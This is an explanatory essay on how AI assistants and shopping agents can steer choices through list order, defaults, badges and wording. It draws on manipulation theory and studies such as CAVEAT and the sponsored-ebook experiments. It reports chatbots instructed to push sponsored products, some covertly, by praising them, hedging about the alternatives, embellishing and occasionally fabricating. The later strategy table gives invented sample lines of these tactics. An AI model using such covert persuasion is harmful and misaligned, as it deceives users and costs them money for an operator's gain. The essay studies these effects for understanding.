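# When ranking and presentation become steering in AI assistants

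## Information, recommendation and manipulation

Many people now ask AI assistants, programs that answer requests in ordinary language, to help them choose things like a phone plan, a hotel or a savings account. The answer has to put the options in some order and give some more room than others, and it may set one as the default. Choice architecture is the way a choice is arranged, including which options a person sees, in what order, with what emphasis, and what happens if the person does nothing. Steering means arranging a choice so that people are more likely to pick a particular option, whether or not it serves them. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about how to define it precisely.

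Suppose a user has $10,000 and asks an assistant where to keep it. Account A pays 4.2% a year. Account B pays 4.0% and makes withdrawals easier. Account C pays 3.6% and earns the assistant's operator, the company that runs it, $50 for each new customer. After a year, A yields $420, B $400 and C $360, so choosing C over A costs the user $60. B is a sensible choice for someone who may need the money at short notice, since the easier access costs only $20 a year. C's main advantages are a quick sign-up and a pleasant app.

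The assistant can favour C without saying anything false. It can list C first, or tag it "quick to open" and spend three lines on its app while giving A one line. It can leave out A and compare only B and C. It can open by asking, "Would you like something you can set up in five minutes?", to which most people would say yes, and then offer C to meet a need the question created. It can also fill in the application for C and ask whether to send it, which makes C the default unless the user objects.

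The prepared form may matter more than it appears to, because users who keep the final say can still end up with something they didn't ask for. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants, some of whom received a letter that suspended an arrangement when the instruction was to cancel it. Of these participants, 75% sent the letter. Eleven of the senders reported that they still wanted to cancel. The others may have come to accept suspension, so the 75% probably reflects both persuasion and inertia.

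### Why no list is neutral

Any list of three savings accounts favours the one it puts first. Sorting by interest rate treats a difference of 0.2 percentage points as more important than easy access to the money, even though the order looks neutral. Alphabetical order favours banks whose names come early in the alphabet. If the assistant asks the user what matters most, the wording of the question can steer the answer.

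Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, coined the word "nudge" for influences of this kind. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) quotes their definition, in which a nudge is any aspect of choice architecture that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Read literally, this covers putting C first as well as putting A first. The defence of nudging therefore depends on its purpose as well as its method. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to help people choose better while leaving them free to choose otherwise. For example, a cafeteria manager can put the healthier food at eye level and keep the other food available.

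Some defenders go further and argue that when some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately should not count as manipulation. The manager must put something at eye level, and a surgeon who describes an operation must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a good counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crowding to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Jones could not avoid bumping into people, but that does not excuse bumping his rival out of the car on purpose.

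The same reply applies to the savings list. The operator has to put the list in some order, but that order need not depend on the operator's own fees. The argument from necessity does establish that "the assistant influenced me" is too weak a complaint. A user with a real grievance has to point to something about how the influence worked or why the operator chose it.

Sunstein accepts that some nudges manipulate but argues that most do not. His test counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that applying the word "sufficiently" requires a value judgement that the test was supposed to supply. They also doubt that true information is always safe. Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, to get the other 10% to pay. Sunstein and Thaler approve of the message, but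 Susser and colleagues call it plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden. A badge reading "most of our customers open C" would raise the same doubt, even if it were accurate.

### Informing, recommending and persuading

"Account A pays 4.2% and account C pays 3.6%" is information. "For money you won't touch this year, take A" is a recommendation, because a reasonable person would hear it as a suggestion to do a particular thing. US brokerage rules have their own legal test for this, but in ordinary life the distinction can be hard to draw. An assistant that answers "where should I put $10,000?" with one account and a button has recommended that account, regardless of any disclaimer. A selection of accurate facts can also be a recommendation if it makes only one option look sensible.

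Susser and colleagues define persuasion narrowly as giving people reasons that they can reflect on and evaluate, including open incentives. A car dealer who wants her staff to work late can point out that shoppers stay out longer in summer, or she can pay overtime. In both cases the staff know what she is doing and decide for themselves. Coercion also leaves people aware of what is happening, but it removes every acceptable option except one. None of the ways of pushing C is coercive, because the user can still ask for A.

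The operator could try honest persuasion, but it might not because an open incentive would lose money. It would have to pay the user $60 to bring C level with A for one year, and it earns only $50, while the quieter methods cost almost nothing.

Not all influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) repeats the philosopher Robert Noggle's example of dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer no argument and forces nobody, yet hardly seems manipulative. The same is probably true of an assistant's friendly tone. Philosophers have made three main proposals that bear on what separates these cases from the form already filled in for C.

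### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The influence typically works through a weakness in how people decide, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Manipulation need not involve a false belief. Susser and colleagues object to it because people lose authorship of their decisions. People can weigh an influence like any other consideration only if they know about it.

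Sunstein raised a difficulty for this by asking how much has to be in the open. Nobody understands all the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that usually hold. Smokers assume that health officials want them to stop. If the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead, the influence would be hidden in the sense that matters. Someone who asks an assistant for a savings account likewise assumes that the first answer is listed first because it suits the request. If C is first because of the fee, that assumption is false, and the user has no easy way to find out.

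*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to lead someone away from the ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it when it is relevant. Desires should follow what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Ways to manipulate include lying, red herrings, leading questions and leaving out what matters. One of Noggle's cases is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on overhead and salaries. Leaving A off the list is the same kind of omission. The three lines about C's app are a red herring if the operator knows that the app matters less than the rate.

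Noggle measures the ideals by the influencer's own beliefs. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes the statement, and it means people can always tell whether they are manipulating someone. It also implies that a sincere adviser with foolish views does not manipulate. Anne Barnhill accepts most of the theory but looks instead to what is actually in the target's interest. In 2025, Noggle reworked the account around inducing mistakes, partly to cover pressure such as nagging, which need not trick anyone.

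Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks at what the manipulator fails to care about. M acts manipulatively towards S when two things hold:

- M wants S to do, think or feel something, b, and uses some method, m, to bring it about.
- M disregards whether m shows S any reasons there may be for b.

The test is whether M would have used the method even if it had shown S no reasons. An operator that puts C first for the fee would have done so regardless of what the position indicated to the user, so it acts manipulatively. An assistant that puts A first to show that A pays most does not act manipulatively. Klenk first called manipulative influence "careless", but changed the term to "indifferent" because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care (*Rethinking Manipulation*, 2024).

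Klenk admits that many ordinary sales are manipulative on this account, since sellers seldom aim to show buyers their reasons, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a weaker accusation, because an operator could agree that its list is manipulative in Klenk's sense without conceding that the list is wrong.

### Intent, secrecy and harm

Small changes to the savings example pull the accounts apart. The table applies each of them to five versions.

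| Version | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator knows A is better, puts C first for the fee and says nothing | Manipulation, if it affects the choice | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Same order, with a plain notice of the fee that the user reads | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the operator still hopes to give C undue weight | Manipulation, if the operator chose the position only because it sells |
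| Software tries many layouts and keeps the one that earns most, which has C on top | Not manipulation, unless someone meant to hide it | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| A designer sincerely but wrongly thinks quick sign-up matters most, and puts C first to point it out | Not manipulation, if the user can see why | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| The assistant preselects A, unexplained, because people tend to accept defaults | Manipulation, if the user cannot see why | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

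The notice in the second row raises the question of whether manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk thinks the hidden-influence account fails to count too many cases as manipulation. One of his cases is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who had no plans for children. As she nears thirty, she sees more and more ads for baby products, knows why, and still begins to doubt her plans. Susser and colleagues hold that when people know about an influence, it is coercion if they cannot resist it, and if they can, they have been moved by bad reasons. That answer seems fair enough for a user who has read about the $50 and takes C anyway. It is less convincing for subscriptions that are tiring to cancel, where people see what the company is doing and still give up.

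Klenk has a further objection that does not depend on examples. If manipulation must stay hidden, an alert user can end it by noticing it, and the natural policy is then to train users rather than restrain operators. Susser and colleagues partly answer this. They accept that manipulation happens only when it succeeds, so they focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An operator can engage in such a practice even if one user sees through it.

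The third row is the hard case on intent, and it may be the common one for assistants. Klenk points to tools that test versions of a web page on visitors and automatically adopt the winner. The owner may want only more sales, and the winning page may contain tricks that nobody asked for. Under Noggle's theory this is not manipulation, because nobody meant to mislead, and Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. Klenk judges indifference by function, so it is enough for manipulation that a layout is there because it sells and that showing people their reasons plays no part in explaining it. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a position in between, requiring only that someone aim to get their way and be reckless about the means. That would cover an operator that switched on the testing and never looked at the result.

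Requiring intent also makes manipulation hard to prove. Noggle accepts this and concludes that society should mostly ask people to examine their own motives rather than punish them. This advice suits friends and couples better than companies. But a company may keep records of its ranking rules and test results, which can be easier to examine than a friend's motives.

The three accounts disagree least about harm, and none makes the $60 loss a condition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues describe friends who know that someone wants to drink less, and who post articles about alcohol and weight gain where that person will see them. The person stays sober, as the friends intended, but they have still manipulated that person. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, treats economic loss as a lesser harm than the loss of autonomy. Barnhill comes closer to requiring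 harm, since she defines manipulation as influence that typically works against the target's self-interest. Under that definition, preselecting A would usually not count as manipulation.

Whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong are separate questions, and researchers who study assistants have begun to ask them separately. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with a chatbot and measured how far their beliefs moved. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benevolent. The researchers also ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on the conversations, and the scores did not track the size of the belief change. Good reasons change beliefs too, so this result does not show that the detectors missed manipulation. It does fit Klenk's argument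 that the same sentence can be innocent or manipulative depending on why someone chose it, as with "C is quick to open", which is true in every version of the savings example.

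## How order and defaults change choices

How much account C gains from being listed first depends on how people read lists, whatever the operator's reason for putting it there. People look at early items more often than late ones. Many stop at the first good enough option and never reach a better one further down. Some also treat rank as a sign of quality because they reasonably assume that whoever made the list put the best options at the top.

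All of these habits produce a position effect, the change in an option's chance of being chosen that is due only to its place in a list. This effect is hard to measure because list-makers usually put good options near the top, and people would choose good options fairly often wherever they appeared.

### A simple model of position

The simplest useful model multiplies two numbers:

chance of selection = chance that a person inspects that position × chance that the person picks the item after inspecting it

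The second number is the item's appeal. Suppose 90% of users look properly at the first savings account on the list, 60% at the second and 40% at the third. Half of the users who look at account A take it, compared with 30% for account B and 20% for account C.

| Account | Appeal once inspected | Share with A first, C last | Share with C first, A last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 45% | 20% |
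| B | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| None | | 29% | 44% |

Reversing the list more than doubles C's share and raises the operator's fees from $400 to $900 for every 100 users, although users think no better of C than before. A still sells slightly more than C from the bottom of the list, so in this example position does not quite outweigh appeal. The reversal also leaves 15 more users in every 100 without an account, which an operator that counted only sales of C would miss.

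Researchers apply models of this type to real data. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) uses a fuller version in which the items compete for a single choice. It takes its values for position and appeal from hotel search results that Expedia, a travel booking site, showed in random order.

In the model, each position has a fixed chance of being inspected. That isn't quite right if people stop when they are satisfied, because the chance then also depends on which accounts are listed above. Suppose every user is willing to read the whole list but takes the first acceptable account, with the same appeal figures as before. In the order A, B, C, 50% take A, 15% take B and 7% take C. In the order C, B, A, 20% take C, 24% take B and 28% take A. C's share nearly triples, even though users are no less willing to read the lower positions, because C no longer comes after more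 appealing accounts.

If people read rank as a sign of quality, an option's appeal also changes with its position. If first place raised C's appeal from 20% to 30%, its share in the original model would be 27% instead of 18%. This effect depends on a belief about the list-maker that may be false, whereas a user who stops early may have no false belief.

### Expedia's shuffled hotels

The cleanest evidence from humans comes from a field experiment at Expedia. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013, with an average of 27 hotels per page. In about two thirds of the searches, Expedia used its normal ranking, which puts the hotels that people seem most likely to click or book near the top. In the rest, it ordered the hotels at random, so a hotel's position did not depend on its quality.

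People still clicked more at the top of the shuffled lists. Ursu compared hotels in different positions after allowing for price, star rating, reviews and location. A hotel in the top five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one below 20th place. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10, 1.4 points for places 11 to 15 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. The average hotel in these lists got a click about 4% of the time, so 6.2 points is a large effect.

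Once someone had clicked on a hotel, though, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. Roughly 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated effect of being in the top five places was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The simple model predicts this result if position affects which hotels people inspect but not how appealing they find them. In Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. A researcher who had only those lists would have mistaken some of the effect of quality for an effect of position.

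Ursu used a quirk of Expedia's search results to test why people click near the top. Expedia often fills positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 with a discount offer for an unnamed hotel, which pushes the next hotel one place down the screen without changing its rank among the named hotels. The displaced hotel's implied quality therefore stays the same, but reaching it takes a little more effort. People clicked on it less, and Ursu concludes that position affects clicks through the effort of searching, not through beliefs about quality. Two other explanations remain possible. People may judge quality by height on the screen without counting hotels, and the discount offer may itself have drawn attention away from the next hotel.

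Ursu put the average position effect at $2.64 in one version of the paper and $1.92 in the version published in a journal (Ursu, 2018). Some earlier estimates, made without random ordering, were as high as $35. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data leave out people who looked at a shuffled list and gave up. This probably makes searching look like less effort than it is.

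Ranking can also help people. In Ursu's simulation, sorting hotels by how much customers would value them benefited consumers by an average of $28.69, at least 40% of it from easier searching. It also raised Expedia's revenue by up to 4.59%. An operator doesn't always have to choose between a useful order and a profitable one, though in account C it does.

These results carry over to assistants only in part. A chat reply with three options fits on one screen, so the third takes little effort to reach. Just placing sponsored books first in a chat had little effect on what people chose. The assistant has more power over the candidate set, the options it considers or shows out of all that exist. In the model, users have no chance of inspecting an account that the assistant leaves out, however good it is. A trading app has a similar effect when it shows users a short list of stocks.

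### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default. Changing the default takes effort. People may also read it as advice, assuming that whoever set it thought it suitable. And they may treat the preselected option as something they already have, so switching feels like giving it up.

All three could apply when an assistant fills in the application for C. The form saves typing, it looks like the assistant's considered choice, and a user who has seen their own name on it may already think of C as their account. The remedies differ. Filling in a form for A as well would even out the effort, but it would do less for a user who took the first form as advice. That user needs to know why the assistant filled in the form for C.

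*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), the main summary of the evidence, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations. If 37% of people choose an option when they have to ask for it, an effect of this size means about 63% would end up with it when it is preselected. The difference of roughly 27 points matches the figure that Columbia Business School gives for choices between two options.

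The results behind the average vary a lot. Most of the studies found that defaults worked, but several found no significant effect and two found that people moved away from the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that 98% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between studies and not chance. It contrasts this with some confident earlier statements, including a 2013 claim that default effects are "both powerful and law-like". Eric Johnson co-authored both that claim and the meta-analysis.

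Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones. The effects were also larger when the default seemed to express a recommendation or reflect the status quo. Since people go to assistants for advice, this is a reason to expect assistants' defaults to have strong effects. That is only an inference, because most of the studies were about forms and enrolment schemes.

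Researchers also dispute how far to trust averages in this field. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies of choice architecture of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Changes to the structure of a decision, such as defaults, had larger effects than most other methods. The paper also found signs of publication bias, which arises when striking results are more likely to be published than disappointing ones. If ten teams test a useless default on small samples, one or two may find a large effect by luck, and if only those teams publish, the default will look powerful.

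Maier and colleagues replied the same year in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They estimated that including the missing studies would lower the average effect to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. This estimate depends on assumptions about which studies are missing. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed a lot between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does very little.

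The correction covers reminders, labels and cafeteria layouts as well as defaults, so it doesn't show that defaults are useless. It does make 0.68 look more like an upper estimate than a safe prediction. Operators and regulators will probably have to test a particular default to find out what it does. Dark-pattern law limits some preselected options regardless of their average effect.

### When an agent reads the page

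Some assistants now shop on a user's behalf. These shopping agents are programs, usually built on a large language model, that search a website, open product pages and sometimes pay. Fatigue doesn't limit how far an agent scrolls, so one might hope that a product's position on the page would no longer affect whether it is chosen.

Some order effects are weaker in AI shopping agents than in people. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with field data on people. The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower listings, but the effect was smaller. They also inspected middle listings least often, a pattern people did not show. Position affected what agents chose mainly when they were set to reason less before acting, and more reasoning reduced the penalty for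 middle listings in every model that had one.

Part of the cause may be how language models work. According to research that MIT News described in 2025, the attention mechanism, which relates each word in the input to others, can favour early text, and each further layer of the model amplifies this effect. Training data can add further bias.

The effect of order also seems to depend on how the agent gets its information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of ten models on pages of search results that differed only in whether a document supporting the right answer or one supporting the wrong answer came first. When the agents had to search for themselves, the order shifted the answers of nine models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the agents instead received five full documents at the start, the researchers detected no order effect in nine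 of the ten. The two set-ups gave the agents different amounts of evidence, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that order has most of its effect while an agent is still deciding what to open and when to stop.

Other tests that showed all the options at once also found small average effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. But one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that position bias was low in most language models and stronger in people when the order was random.

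In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that a product's position strongly affected how often AI shopping agents chose it, even though all the products were on one page. They built a mock shop called ACES, which showed agents eight products and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The effects persisted when the agents got a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce them.

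The best position on the page also differed between models. All three favoured the top row, but according to Columbia Business School's account of the work, GPT-4.1 leaned to the left, Claude Sonnet 4 to the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right. A shop that wanted to steer agents would therefore need to know which models its visitors used. The models date from 2025, and Allouah and colleagues found that an update could reshuffle market shares, so the exact figures have probably changed.

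### Badges and preselected products

ACES also tested highlighting, or making one option or feature more noticeable, by adding badges to products. The table shows how each badge changed the chance that an agent would choose a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Agent | With a "Sponsored" badge | With an "Overall Pick" badge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
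| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The agents seem to have distrusted advertising and trusted the shop's endorsement. The penalty for being sponsored was small, however, and a seller who pays for sponsorship usually gets a better position along with the "sponsored" badge. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the second row to the first helped a seller about as much as halving the price. An agent can therefore mark down sponsored products and still buy more of them. The "Overall Pick" badge is a greater worry if the shop awards it for its own profit, because the agents treated it as evidence of quality.

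Badge effects are easier to compare when expressed as prices. Allouah and colleagues calculate that a seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge between 65% and 138% more, depending on the model, without losing sales. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) applies the same idea to a range of marketing cues and finds that agents respond to some and not others, in a pattern that doesn't simply match people's. The tricks that work on human shoppers are therefore an unreliable guide to those that will work on their agents.

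Defaults also influence AI agents' choices. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested 3,600 agents, built on six models, in a simulated grocery shop. Each agent bought one of two products in six categories, such as milk and pasta. Some agents found one product already selected. Others saw a notice that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers switched which product the nudge favoured, so that without any nudge the favoured product would be chosen half the time.

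In the control group, agents chose the target option about half the time. Preselecting it raised its share to 92% for agents with reasoning switched off and 86% for agents that reasoned at length. The satisfaction notice raised it to 96% and 98%, respectively. More reasoning slightly weakened the default's effect and slightly strengthened the social cue's. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes how a page influences an agent but doesn't make the agent more robust.

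That conclusion may be a little harsh. The agents were told to select their "preferred product", with no mention of price or quality, so they had hardly any reason to reject the preselected milk. A customer satisfaction score, if true, is also real information that a careful shopper might well follow. The experiment shows that a page's design can determine nearly every choice the user has left open, but not what happens when the design conflicts with something the user asked for.

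### When the page works against the request

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CAVEAT*, using nine simulated marketplaces for things like lodging, groceries and second-hand goods. They gave agents requests that combined requirements with preferences, such as a laptop under $1,000 that was the lightest and had the longest battery life. Each request had a single right answer, because exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every preference.

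Each task came in two versions with the same products, prices and facts. One had a neutral page, and the other used eight steering methods from ordinary commercial practice, including sponsored placement, preferential ranking, preselected extras, and "drip pricing", where part of the cost appears only late in the purchase. The methods favoured randomly chosen products, but never the best one. None involved false statements about a product, and the agent could always find the true price and features before buying.

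Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on neutral pages and 17.3% of the time on steered ones. The strongest of the five, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues then tested this model with one steering method at a time in their general shop, where it had a perfect score without steering. Sponsored placement alone cut the score to 63.3%, preferential ranking to 75.0% and drip pricing to 83.3%. Each of the other five methods, including preselected extras, lowered it by between 1.7 and 10 points.

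The default determined almost every choice in the grocery shop but had little effect here. The studies used different models and kinds of default, but the most likely explanation is that these agents had a clear goal to check the preselected option against. Having a goal helped less against ranking, probably because an agent can't check a product it hasn't found.

In a further test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results in 60 runs. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The simple model of position can't explain this, because if the move had changed only the chance of inspection, a product that agents never bought after 45 inspections should still have sold almost nothing.

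Li and colleagues infer that prominence changes how an agent treats a product it has already seen. But early stopping could produce the same numbers even if the agent's judgment of the product didn't change. An agent that sees an acceptable laptop first may buy it before finding a better one. Either way, the result differs from Ursu's, where position stopped mattering after the click.

Stopping early was certainly the problem in the largest version of the test, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of runs on neutral pages. On steered pages it failed in all 50 runs, and every time it stopped on page 1 and bought something that met the basic requirements. In the smaller shop, more reasoning had raised the same model's score on steered pages from 51.7% to 90.0%, but it didn't help when the agent had to look for the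 evidence first.

CAVEAT is a stress test and does not estimate how often agents fail in real shops. Real rankings usually reflect quality to some degree, as Expedia's did, and stopping early does less harm when the first page is fairly good. A shop also has no reason to hide the best product if that product is profitable. Newer models may do better, since scores on steered pages rose from one generation to the next. But the setting with every form of steering switched on is less extreme than it looks, because sponsored placement alone caused most of the strongest model's drop in score.

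### How the page reaches a user who never sees it

In another version of the $10,000 example, the assistant's operator earns nothing from account C, but the comparison site the assistant searches does earn a fee. The site lists C first and puts A on its third page. The assistant reads the first page, finds several accounts that meet the request and stops. It tells the user that C is the best account it found, which is true, and gives sensible reasons.

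The user sees a short, well-argued answer but not the page behind it. A person browsing the site might have noticed a "Sponsored" label or the link to page two, but the user won't know about either unless the assistant mentions it. The answer may even look more neutral than the site, since the assistant has no stake in C.

The simple model needs one more step to describe this. A's chance of selection is now the chance that the agent inspects it, times the chance that the agent then shortlists it, times the chance that the user picks it from the shortlist. Suppose the agent inspects A 95% of the time when it is on page one and 20% of the time when it is on page three. Suppose also that the agent shortlists A in 80% of the cases where it inspects it, and that 60% of users then choose it. Moving A from page one to page three cuts its chance of selection from about 46% to about 10%. More careful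 users can do little about this, because even if every user picked A whenever it was shortlisted, A would be selected only 16% of the time from page three.

This also makes it harder to say who manipulated whom. The site's owners may have designed the page years ago for human visitors. The assistant's operator may not know that its agent stops after one page, and the user never saw the page. If manipulation requires someone with a hidden purpose, there may be no manipulator on the assistant's side, even though the user has still lost $60 of interest.

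The user's own wording can also bias the choice, independently of the site. Li and colleagues gave agents requests with two preferences of equal weight and changed only which came first. Of the products they had inspected, agents bought the one that was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Some wrote that the user wanted to prioritise the first preference, though the user had expressed no such priority. Someone who asks for "easy access and a good rate" might therefore get a different savings account from someone who asks for "a good rate and easy access".

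Telling the agent to be careful helped only a little. Li and colleagues wrote instructions to search widely, keep to the user's stated goals and verify before buying, and on the 88-page task these raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 0% to 13.3%. A more structured approach raised it to 80.0%. The agent had to write down the user's requirements before browsing, and it had a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough and whether any missing fact could change the answer. The score was 66.7% with the checking tool alone and 6.7% with the written requirements alone, so most of the gain seems to have come from getting the agent to look past the first page. In the smaller shop, with a weaker model, the structured approach took 2.6 times as long.

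## How wording and questions steer a conversation

Once an assistant has found some savings accounts, it still has to describe them, and the user can reply. Unlike a fixed list, a chat assistant can then compare account A with account C, answer a doubt about C, suggest a reason for wanting C that the user hadn't thought of, and choose what to ask next. This can help someone who knows little about savings accounts, but it also gives the operator more ways to favour C.

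Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, compare chatbots with adverts and ranked lists. An advert can respond to a search term, and a shop's ranking can draw on what a customer bought before, but neither can adapt to what the customer has just said. In their example, a user wants a weekend away nearby. The chatbot remarks that the local weather is unreliable, adds that sunnier places are a short flight away, and passes the user to an affiliated travel agent. The user may enjoy the trip, but it is a bigger purchase than they intended to make.

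Advice like this can change what people believe about an option and how much they care about each of its features. Beliefs are easier to check. A saver can look up whether C pays 3.6%, but not whether a quick sign-up should matter more than $60 a year.

Werner and colleagues also ran an early experiment with GPT-4, then among the most advanced language models. They told it to ask participants about their preferences and, without lying, subtly steer them towards one of two products. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if steered towards the other product, and 39% did not notice the steering. It also worked on people who did notice, though less strongly. But the purchase was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following the chatbot's advice.

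### The sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides better evidence from two experiments, run in January and February 2026 with 2,012 people in the US who regularly read ebooks. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

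Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The detection score in the last column is explained below.

| Version | How it promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, placement only | Ordinary search results with sponsored books at the top of each page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | A chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
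| Chat, persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the books | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to persuade without letting people notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement had very little effect. The result for search was statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. The result for chat with placement alone was somewhat above chance but not reliably different from search. The persuading chatbot used the same interface and placement for the sponsored books, so the further 34.4 percentage points must come from what it wrote.

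The chat versions used five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models within any version, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one company's model.

### How the chatbots persuaded

The researchers read samples of the conversations and catalogued eleven strategies, six for making a book more attractive and five for making one less so. The table applies them to the savings accounts, with C as the sponsored option. The wording is invented and assumes the assistant knows only the account facts given earlier.

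| Strategy | What an assistant might write |
| --- | --- |
| Positive amplification | "C is a fantastic account and you'll love it." |
| Social proof | "Savers everywhere are switching to C." |
| Personalisation | "You mentioned how busy you are, so C could have been made for you." |
| Embellishment (plausible, but nothing in the data supports it) | "Critics have praised C's app." |
| Hard fabrication (the data contradict it) | "C pays 4.5%." |
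| Sponsorship legitimisation | "C is a sponsored partner, which means we chose it with care." |
| Active hedging | "A might suit you, though the sign-up could test your patience." |
| Understated description | "A is a savings account." |
| Negative contrast | "A is clumsier to use than C." |
| Negative embellishment | "Some customers find A's service slow." |
| Negative fabrication | "A pays only 3%." |

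Salvi and colleagues had three language models label all 1,207 conversations in which a chatbot tried to persuade people, and counted a strategy only when all three agreed. In the plain persuasion version, the chatbots used amplified praise 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest. The gap was 65 points for personalisation, 43 for embellishment and 33 for social proof. Fabrication was rare, with a gap of 3 points. The chatbots also hedged about the other books 55 points more often than about the sponsored ones, and described the other books flatly 42 points more often.

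Hedging and flat descriptions had the strongest links with sponsored choices. When the chatbot hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one, the conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than when it hedged about both kinds equally. The corresponding figures were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalisation. Praise had no clear link, probably because the chatbots praised sponsored books so consistently that there was little variation to compare.

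These links may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their strategies as each conversation went on. If a reader seemed interested in a sponsored book, the chatbot might have said less about the others, and the reader might have chosen that book anyway. Still, the pattern makes advertising harder to police. An inspector can check an advert for C for false claims about C, but a dull sentence about A contains no claim to check, and the user may not realise that it is part of C's promotion. The chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, rather like the assistant that writes three lines about C's app and one about A.

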